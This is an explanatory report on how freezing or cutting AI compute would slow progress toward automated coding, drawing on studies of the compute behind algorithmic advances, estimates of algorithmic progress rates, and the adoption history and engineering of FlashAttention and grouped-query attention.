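After US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on building new AI data centres, one of the model's developers separately estimated what would happen if compute stopped growing but was not cut. Under one set of assumptions, the model predicts an Automated Coder in 2030 if compute keeps growing, and in 2039 if the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027. The wait from that point would be twelve years instead of three, so progress would be four times slower.

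This factor of four has two parts. Growth in training compute accounts for roughly half of progress, and that half disappears. The other half comes from better algorithms, and it slows because experiments stop growing. The developer attributes about 70% of the current growth in research effort to compute and the rest to hiring, so without new chips, effort grows at about 30% of its old rate. The slowdown toward 30% is gradual, because research effort doesn't drop when the freeze begins. Over the twelve years, algorithmic progress averages about half its old pace, so total progress averages about a quarter of its old pace.

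A later freeze delays the Automated Coder less, because by 2029 the company has already bought most of the chips it needs to build it. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, after 2.2 years rather than the 1.2 it would take with continued growth. The step from there to superintelligence still takes four years instead of 1.3. The developer thinks the true slowdown is slightly larger, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design.

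The fourfold and sixfold estimates have different baselines, so they multiply. Progress is four times slower with a freeze in 2027 than with continued growth, and five or six times slower with a cut than with the freeze. Together, these slowdowns turn the three years to an Automated Coder into about sixty. No model of AI research can be trusted that far ahead, but the result shows how much depends on whether compute recovers.

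A reader of the tenfold estimate simulated the leading laboratory losing 90% of its present and future compute, with damage to its chip suppliers. In the simulation, this delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, or by only six months if the loss came shortly before the decisive training run would have finished.

### How far to trust the estimate

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of its forecasters trusts the model's predictions of when AI will automate coding more than its predictions of what happens afterward. The factor of six applies mainly to that later period.

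Much of the range from 3.5 to 8 comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* attributes between 35% and 55% of recent progress to algorithms. The 55% figure corresponds to algorithms improving about 6.3-fold a year. With the same growth in compute, 35% would mean about 2.3-fold. This rate helps determine b. If research effort grows 1.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 6.3-fold, ideas can't be getting much harder to find, and b is about 0.26. If algorithms improve 2.3-fold, b is about 0.56. With e = 0.6, the slowdown is 4.8 in the first case and 5.5 in the second.

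The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run, but real developers sometimes start again from scratch, for example to use a new architecture. In the earlier example, the company with 120 units of effective compute adds 20 a year after the cut, so rebuilding that total would take six years, compared with about seven months on its full budget. Restarts therefore make the slowdown from a cut larger than estimated.

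Companies could also adapt in ways that reduce the harm from the cut. A company short of chips would look for research that needs fewer of them, but the model cannot represent this. The model also cuts compute for training, experiments and AI agents by the same proportion, although the company would presumably protect whichever use helped it most.

The value of e is harder to judge. The forecasters got it by polling AI researchers, few of whom can have worked at a leading laboratory that lost nine tenths of its chips. They also acknowledge that a single value may not hold over a tenfold range, at least today. If people and chips are poor substitutes, each further loss of compute does more harm than the last, because a growing share of the staff lacks the compute to run experiments.

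Economists measure substitution with a number called ρ. At zero, e stays the same however much compute a company loses, and the more negative ρ is, the worse one input replaces the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates, at second hand, and −0.4 as the value Epoch AI used. If labour and compute start with equal weight and labour stays constant, a tenfold cut reduces research effort as follows:

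| ρ | Fall in research effort | Slowdown N (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 5.3 |
| −0.15 | 3.5-fold | 5.6 |
| −0.4 | 4.1-fold | 6.1 |
| −1.2 | 5.9-fold | 7.5 |

Cutting compute therefore changes research effort more than increasing it by the same factor does. At ρ = −0.4, ten times as much compute raises research effort only about 2.5-fold, the same gain that the forecasters assume for today, while a tenth of the compute lowers it 4.1-fold. Estimating e from the gain gives 0.4 and a 4.6-fold slowdown, whereas estimating it from the loss gives 0.6 and a slowdown of about sixfold.

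## How much computing power it takes to find better algorithms

The sixfold estimate uses a poll of researchers to estimate the value of experiments. Published research offers firmer evidence, but its findings seem to conflict. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute behind 36 methods and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new methods at several scales and concluded that limits on compute might slow progress substantially.

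If researchers can find good methods with few chips, a shortage slows only the part of progress that comes from compute, which is roughly half. If they can't, it also slows the half that comes from better algorithms. Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much a method is worth to a developer with a given compute budget. A shortage could therefore make new methods less valuable even if it didn't make them harder to invent.

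### The compute behind 36 methods

Barnett started with two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The catalogue covers methods that these models or their predecessors used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. The dollar figures below assume an H100 that rents for $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed.

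| Method | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Cost at 2020s prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into word fragments) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | $20 |
| Transformer (the architecture of today's language models) | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do part of a Transformer's arithmetic) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to divide compute between model size and data) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
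| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words ahead) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | $870,000 |

Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these rearrange the same arithmetic to give a mathematically identical answer, so they can be checked without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's working data among many chips, used almost no FLOP but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Barnett therefore also recorded hardware speed where the papers gave it.

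Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a cap. Limiting them to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half. So would limiting them to eight H100s. Counting the entries in Barnett's catalogue shows how the answer depends on the date:

| Cap on compute | All 36 methods | The 8 methods from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 fit | 0 fit |
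| 10²² FLOP | 24 fit | 1 fits |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 fit | 3 fit |

The half of the methods that could have been developed under a strict compute cap are mostly older ones. Among methods that took more than a negligible amount of compute to develop, the amount used has grown 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would cost a little over $2 million. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute frontier developers used to train models in 2025.

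Researchers with more chips run bigger experiments, and DeepSeek itself developed five of the eight methods from 2024, so the growth doesn't prove that newer methods need more compute. Under a cap on compute, researchers could test at smaller sizes, stop unpromising runs earlier or run the same chips for longer. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower limit on the compute researchers used, but the work may have needed less.

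### What the published experiments leave out

The published experiments behind the catalogue's 36 important methods used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and repeating them would cost about $3.3 million. OpenAI spent more than a thousand times as much, roughly $4.5 billion, of its 2024 R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs, according to Denain and Wu's estimates.

Part of the explanation is that papers leave out failed ideas and preliminary trials, and few papers in the catalogue include large-scale tests. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 ideas at 10²¹ FLOP each. Three look promising, so it tests them again at 10²³ FLOP each, and the one that still works gets a final trial at 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a paper that describes only the first successful test would report 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total. Nearly all of the total comes from the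 larger tests, not from the small-scale tests of the 19 ideas that fail.

In two of the catalogue's cases, a developer repeated somebody else's work before relying on it. Fill-in-Middle, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in the original paper, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check it. DeepSeek's own version of multi-token prediction took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half as much as the original. If every adopter does the same, the industry will use computing power on the same method many times over.

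OpenAI's budget can't show how many experiments progress requires, because a rich company may run experiments of little value, and some of the money presumably went to other work, such as generating training data. The smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are better evidence. They had less money and could copy published methods, yet they still spent far more on experiments than on final training runs.

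Counting methods also gives each one equal weight. A cap that rules out half of them could remove almost none or almost all of their combined value, depending on which half it rules out.

### Removing methods from a small model

To measure the value of individual methods, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reversed one modern improvement at a time. They recorded how much more compute the model needed each time to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

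The largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing the point in each layer at which the network rescales its numbers. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older rule. A better way of marking each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer mathematical function inside each layer gave a 1.17-fold gain. Different schedules for reducing the size of the parameter adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

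These gains don't multiply, since reversing four improvements together made the model only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected if each acted independently. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that modern components work well together, so replacing just one with an older part reduces efficiency more than it would in an old design.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, which processes text one word at a time. All the improvements together, including the change of architecture, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Other studies' estimates add 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76-fold. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which left a factor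 of about 290 unexplained.

### How the same method can be worth 2-fold or 64-fold

The missing factor could come from methods whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. Suppose an old method and a new one both reach a certain quality with one unit of compute. For each further step in quality, the old method needs ten times as much compute, while the new one needs only five times as much.

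| Steps in quality | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 8-fold |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 15,625 | 64-fold |

A student with one unit of compute would gain nothing from the new method, while a company with 15,625 units would get a 64-fold advantage. If overheads doubled the compute the new method needed at every scale, it would do worse than the old one at one unit but still have a 32-fold advantage at 15,625 units. A researcher who tested it only at the smallest scale would reject it.

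Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, even though its architecture stayed the same. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At a lower loss, which both designs need more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute budgets and a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer at 2023 budgets, around 10²² FLOP.

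The Chinchilla scaling laws helped more at large scale for another reason. The Kaplan scaling laws, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, recommended using most of any extra compute to train a bigger model. With a thousand times as much compute, a developer following them would make the model about 155 times as large and use only 6.5 times as much data. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that both should grow about equally, or roughly 32-fold each in this example. The two recommendations are nearly the same around the scale of the Kaplan experiments, but they differ more as compute grows. By 2023, the correction improved compute efficiency about 3.7-fold.

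With these effects included, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction provide 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The remaining unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from data or from many small improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues have good evidence for a steeper slope within the range they tested, but the large numbers are extrapolations. Their biggest models had 29 million parameters, and they had to extend the curves to compute budgets about a hundred thousand times larger. If their estimate of the difference in slope between the two architectures is off by 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They may also have tuned the LSTMs less well than specialists would have, which would exaggerate the gap.

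### Progress on a fixed budget

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of these results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. With the actual growth from 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even that slower pace depends almost entirely on the switch to the Transformer.

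On the earlier figures, a doubling of chip prices delays effective compute by between 3.3 and 6 months, depending on how much of algorithmic progress needs growing compute. Forethought's comparison suggests that roughly half of it does. The delay would then be about 4.7 months, even if researchers found every new method on schedule, because they would apply each one at a smaller scale.

Mixture-of-experts may make the dependence on compute stronger. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a fixed 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites later studies that estimate a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Those two estimates are very inconsistent, although both studies find that the gain increases with compute. Some other methods help less as compute increases. One study Forethought cites found that filtering out poor training data helps at small compute budgets but becomes useless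 or harmful at very large ones.

The largest gap in this evidence is on reasoning models, because they get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Forethought thinks this training depends on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. But nobody has measured how the gain from it changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

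### Techniques that help small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that help at any scale. They trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and compared how many training steps each technique needed to match the plain model. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Smaller model | Larger model |
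|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (mark the positions of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when a model writes text) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (lets each word refer to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

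Sanderson and colleagues call the first three techniques compute-independent and conclude that models could keep improving even if hardware stopped improving. The combined gain of about 3.5-fold partly supports them, since a group with very few chips can achieve it. But the gain fell to 1.8-fold in a model only about twice as large, which casts some doubt on the label because compute-independent techniques should work equally well at every scale.

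The last two techniques only loosely fit the label "compute-dependent". They stopped doing harm as the model grew, but they never became useful within the tested range. Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full-sized run takes about 600,000, so they may have measured which techniques most speed up early learning.

FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Because it does the same arithmetic in less time, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can fit in more training. This benefit matters in a shortage, but counting operations doesn't capture it.

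### Can small experiments find the big improvements?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues from the same research that the most valuable methods need large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. Josephson roughly estimates that compute-dependent methods account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, although few developers can afford runs at the largest scale.

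The Transformer supports Davidson's argument. It depends on scale more than any other method in these studies, yet its inventors ran all their published experiments on one machine with eight chips. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original results that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as the best earlier translation systems, so its inventors could recognise the improvement without seeing a 352-fold gain.

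Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, and found that the Transformer improves faster than the LSTM as compute grows. A laboratory can therefore look for scale-dependent methods with little compute by testing each idea at several small sizes and comparing how fast the results improve, though it can't be sure how large the gain will be.

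The Kaplan scaling laws show how small experiments can mislead. They were extrapolated from small models, left some of the parameters out of the count and used the same warm-up period, in which training starts gently, for every model size. The error lasted two years, and the paper that corrected it used about 10²³ FLOP, more than 2,500 times as much as the Transformer paper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by an outsider to the field, suggests that nobody noticed sooner because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. If that is right, a shortage of chips would have delayed the correction but also made it less urgent.

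Josephson replies to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Using 100 of them for a month costs about $150,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but a lot for a university group. Higher chip prices would therefore hurt research outside the leading laboratories sooner than research inside them.

More compute may also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer. With 2026 compute budgets, even a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and the advantage would still be obvious. At a small scale, careless tuning could hide the advantage entirely. If so, scarce chips would slow research by requiring more skill from researchers.

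### How fast do algorithms improve?

The yearly rate affects every delay calculation, and published estimates of it differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Some measure progress at the frontier, where the best models get more capability from the same compute. Others measure catch-up, where developers need less compute each year to repeat something a model has already done. Catch-up can be much faster, because a follower can train on the answers of the model it wants to match. DistilBERT, an early example, did not advance the frontier, but it kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

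| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning methods since 2018, without the Transformer or Chinchilla | about 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training methods and data, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2025) | A mixture of methods and hardware efficiency | about 4-fold |
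| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including after pre-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

MIRI's figure comes from plotting the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability, and measuring how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year. The higher figure, 57-fold before rounding, is a weighted average, with the weights chosen by judgement. Individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, often based on fewer than seven models. Epoch AI therefore calls estimates of this kind very noisy, and says that such extreme results undermine its trust in the method.

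Critics also object that a wasteful model can set the starting point. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one capability level, and within about a week Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached it with far less compute, though no one had invented a better algorithm in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reduces the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so these two models don't explain most of the result. Other problems may inflate it further. Newer developers train more deliberately for the tests, and reasoning models use extra compute for every answer, which an estimate based on training compute doesn't include. Even so, one of the critics predicted that the compute needed to match a leading Chinese model of September 2025 would fall nearly 13-fold in a year. The dispute is therefore about whether catch-up is nearer 10-fold or 60-fold a year, and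 neither number describes progress at the frontier.

The lower estimates also have problems. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI concedes that this could bias the result substantially in either direction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that Amodei's fourfold estimate may count some gains twice. For example, a company that buys more chips might achieve only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%, because more chips are harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restore the 60%, someone could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the growth in chips already includes it.

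Better data may account for much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the newer model nearly a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in architecture and training methods produced a gain that large, since the two models look fairly similar. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment on small models that separated improvements in the model from improvements in its training text. The datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. Taken at face value, the results imply that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though Patel and Han call that reading naive.

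*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* illustrates the mixture with nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. The essay roughly divides this 600-fold saving over seven years into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 1.9-fold a year. If data is the largest source of progress, a chip shortage may slow progress less, because developers can pay people to write and select text without using many chips. They would still need chips to test the results and to generate the large amounts of training text that models now write.

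The faster algorithms improve, the more it matters whether their progress depends on compute. When algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, a doubling of chip prices delays effective compute by 3.9 months if their progress is independent of compute, and by 6 months if it depends on compute entirely. When they improve tenfold a year, the delays are 2.3 and 6 months.

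## FlashAttention: from paper to standard practice

FlashAttention speeds up part of a Transformer's arithmetic and gives the same answers as the code it replaced, so a developer risks very little by switching to it. Yet it took two years to become standard, according to one published timeline. Other reasonable end points for that timeline give different figures.

### What attention computes

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention is the step in each layer of a Transformer that lets a token draw information from the others. The layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the average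 of the values under those weights. For N tokens, with d numbers in each list:

S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV

S and P are tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million pairs, so at two bytes per entry, each table takes 134 megabytes. A layer usually runs several copies of attention side by side, called heads, each with its own S and P. With 32 heads, a layer needs 4.3 gigabytes for the S tables and the same again for the P tables. A text twice as long needs four times as much memory for these tables.

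A table of that size does not fit in a GPU's fast on-chip memory. The A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which moves up to 2 terabytes a second. Each of its 108 processing units also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these move about 19 terabytes a second. One 134-megabyte table is roughly 700 times the size of one unit's on-chip memory. Standard code therefore wrote S to the slower high-bandwidth memory, read it back to apply softmax, wrote P, and read P back to multiply it by the values.

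### Working in blocks

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed these trips. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. It computes the scores for one pair of blocks, adds their contribution to the output, and discards them before loading the next pair, so it never builds the full table.

Softmax makes it harder to process a row in pieces, because each weight depends on the sum of the whole row. FlashAttention solves this by keeping running totals. Suppose that a token attends to four others, that their scores after exponentiation are 2, 6, 4 and 8, and that their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The weighted average is 580/20 = 29. A GPU that has processed only the first two tokens can store the sum of their exponentiated scores, 8, and the sum of those scores multiplied by their values, 140. The other two tokens add 12 and 440 to these totals,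 and dividing 580 by 20 at the end gives 29 again. FlashAttention also tracks the largest score so far and subtracts it before taking exponentials, which could otherwise grow too large to store. When it finds a larger score, it rescales the earlier totals.

During training, a GPU needs the tables a second time to work out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block, which takes extra arithmetic but saves time overall. Dao and colleagues measured this for a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens on an A100:

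| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to and from high-bandwidth memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Moving 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds at the A100's peak memory bandwidth, so the standard version spent at least about half its time on transfers. Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations, but they often ignored the time needed to move data, so many of their methods ran no faster in practice.

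FlashAttention sped up the training of whole models less than it sped up attention alone. Training the medium-sized GPT-2 on eight A100s took 6.9 days with FlashAttention, compared with 11.5 days using Megatron-LM, Nvidia's optimised training library, and 21 days using the Hugging Face library. For BERT-large, training time fell from 20 minutes, then the record, to 17.4. By the delay formula, the 1.7-fold gain over Megatron-LM equals 4.6 months of compute growth at fourfold a year.

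FlashAttention also used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods, because its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with four times as much context in 3.6 days, while Megatron-LM took 4.7 days with the original context length.

### Five dates for one technique

Dao and colleagues published the FlashAttention paper in May 2022. They entered the method in MLPerf 2.0, an industry speed contest whose results came out that June, according to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms. Training libraries such as Megatron-LM, MosaicML's Composer and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX added it separately. Developers who used none of these libraries had to install the code and connect it to their models themselves.

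This changed on 15 March 2023, when version 2.0 of PyTorch, the library in which most AI researchers write their models, added an attention function that could run FlashAttention for both training and inference. The function, still in beta, picks the fastest program available for the user's model and chip, and falls back on ordinary attention if none fits (PyTorch, 2023). FlashAttention required 16-bit numbers, an A100 or newer Nvidia chip, and heads of no more than 128 numbers. In April, Pasqualin, Guessous and colleagues (2023) reported in *가속화된 트랜스포머로 대규모 언어 모델 가속화하기* that it cut the training time of nanoGPT, a small GPT model, from about 143 to 113 milliseconds per batch.

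Some models' code was slower to call the new function. PyTorch's *Out of the box acceleration and memory savings of 🤗 decoder models* describes an add-on that connected it to Hugging Face's language models. But the programming blog Clay-Atlas (2024) found that Hugging Face's main code for Mistral did not yet call it in October 2023. By August 2024, the code for Llama, Mistral and Gemma used it unless the user had installed the newer FlashAttention-2 directly.

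FlashAttention-2, released in July 2023, divides the work across the chip better than the original version. PyTorch added it in version 2.2 on 30 January 2024, and PyTorch (2024) reported that it roughly doubled the speed of the attention function. In July 2024, PyTorch (2024) wrote that most libraries now used FlashAttention and that it had helped context lengths grow from 2,000–4,000 tokens to 128,000 or more.

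The two-year figure comes from *What Actually Works* by Petros Lamb (writing as lambpetros). Lamb dates FlashAttention's adoption as standard practice to May 2024 because major models of that year, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, used it or similar programs by default.

| End point | Date | Months since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a speed contest | June 2022 | 1 |
| Support in PyTorch 2.0 | March 2023 | 10 |
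| FlashAttention-2 in PyTorch 2.2 | January 2024 | 20 |
| Default in major open models (Lamb) | May 2024 | 24 |
| Use by most libraries (PyTorch) | July 2024 | 26 |

Lamb's timeline dates PyTorch support for FlashAttention from version 2.2, which is 10 months too late. PyTorch already supported FlashAttention by then, and version 2.2 upgraded it. PyTorch therefore added support 10 months after the paper rather than 20.

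The estimate of 24 months to majority use is more defensible, but it is probably too high. Lamb infers adoption from model cards and technical reports, which developers publish with the finished model. They must have chosen their attention code before training began, perhaps many months earlier. Lamb names IBM's Granite 13B as the first major model openly confirmed to use FlashAttention, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have added it to their private training code in the summer of 2022 without telling anyone. Majority use among open models probably came between 10 and 24 months after the paper, but nobody outside the companies knows when it came among closed models.

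### Grouped-query attention

Grouped-query attention addresses another memory problem. When generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value needs 2.6 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. For a context of 128K tokens (131,072), that comes to 344 gigabytes, which is more than four A100s can hold.

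*GQA* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google, proposed that each group of heads share one set of keys and values while keeping separate queries. If the 64 heads form eight groups, the store shrinks eightfold to 43 gigabytes. An older method had all heads share a single set, which saves more memory but leaves the model less flexible. The paper also showed that developers can convert an existing model by averaging the weights that produce its keys and values, then training it for a small fraction of its original number of steps so that it can adapt.

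Lamb estimates that the technique took about 12 months to spread. Mistral 7B used it in September 2023, four months after the paper, and by 2024 it was the most common form of attention in the open models Lamb examined, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The technique performs the same matrix multiplications on smaller inputs, so a developer can adopt it in the next training run by changing a few lines in the model's definition. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that it also works well with FlashAttention, because fewer keys and values mean less data to move.

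FlashAttention should have been easier to adopt than grouped-query attention in one respect, because it doesn't change a model's answers or require retraining, whereas grouped-query attention does both. The difference in Lamb's figures suggests that low-level code was the bigger obstacle. But here too, which method spread faster depends on what counts as adoption. FlashAttention was in public use within a month, though only in its inventors' contest entry, while grouped-query attention took four months to reach Mistral 7B.

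### The 12, 24 and 36-month rule

Lamb draws a general rule from these two cases and a third, the slower spread of mixture-of-experts models. The rule predicts how long a technique will take to become standard from how much of the surrounding software has to change.

| What has to change | Lamb's example | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's definition | Grouped-query attention | 12–18 months |
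| Low-level GPU programs, called kernels | FlashAttention | 24–30 months |
| The systems that serve the model to users | Mixture-of-experts | 36–48 months |

The mechanism is plausible because somebody has to write a new kernel, test it on different models and chips, and get it into a library before ordinary engineers can use it. A new serving system needs the same work, plus a way to spread the model across machines and balance the load between them.

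The evidence for the numbers is much weaker. Lamb has one case per category and drew up the categories already knowing the outcomes, so the fit of all three cases doesn't test the rule. Any three techniques with different lags would have produced some rule of this kind. The cases are also all successes. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace a network's fixed functions with adjustable curves, would need new kernels too, but Lamb found no large-scale use of them. Applied to a new kernel-level technique in 2024, the rule would have predicted widespread use in 2026, although the technique was more likely never to be widely used.

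Other explanations fit the same three cases. FlashAttention is most useful for long texts, and demand for long contexts grew a lot in 2023 and 2024, so its adoption may have lagged partly because there was less need for it earlier. Lamb acknowledges that vendors' priorities and hype also matter, and that the rule describes public information about language models on GPUs between 2023 and 2025.

Lamb says that a kernel-level change becoming standard in less than a year, for example, would refute the rule. FlashAttention-2 arguably meets that condition. It appeared in July 2023, was in PyTorch six months later and, by Lamb's own dating, was standard practice within ten months. But it fitted into an attention function that PyTorch had already built for its predecessor, so most of the integration work was done. This supports Lamb's idea that the amount of integration work determines the lag,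 but it also shows that the type of change is a poor measure of that work.

### Why new chips need new code

Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their FlashAttention code might not carry over from one generation of GPUs to the next. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that FlashAttention-2 reached 50–73% of peak speed on the A100 but only 35% on its successor, the H100. FlashAttention-2 made little use of the H100's ability to fetch data and multiply matrices while other work continues. FlashAttention-3 assigns some groups of threads to fetch data and others to calculate, and it overlaps softmax with the matrix multiplications. It reached 75% of peak speed and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2.

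FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that Nvidia removed the matrix instruction the code relied on, and that the replacement uses a new kind of on-chip memory.

A direct translation would also have been slow, because some parts of the chip had improved more than others. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many clock cycles one processing unit needs for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, with heads of 128 numbers. The matrix multiplications take 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles on the B200 and would take 2,048 on the H100, which multiplies half as fast per cycle. But a unit on either chip computes only 16 exponentials per cycle, so softmax takes 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles on both. The exponentials could run during the multiplications on the H100,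 which took twice as long. Both take equally long on the B200, so any gap in the schedule adds time.

FlashAttention-4 gets around this by computing 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The error is negligible at the precision models use. The program also skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax, rescaling only when a new score would make the stored totals more than 256 times too large. It reaches 71% of the B200's peak speed.

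Nvidia's B300 then doubled the number of exponentials per cycle to 32, as *FLAMIA* (2026) notes. The same block needs only 512 cycles for softmax on that chip, so the polynomial trick became less valuable within a single chip generation. On the B200, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3%, although their version was 1.5% slower at one common task. Code for Blackwell gaming cards can't make full use of the data-centre chips, according to *MpFA* (2026), because the two move data differently.

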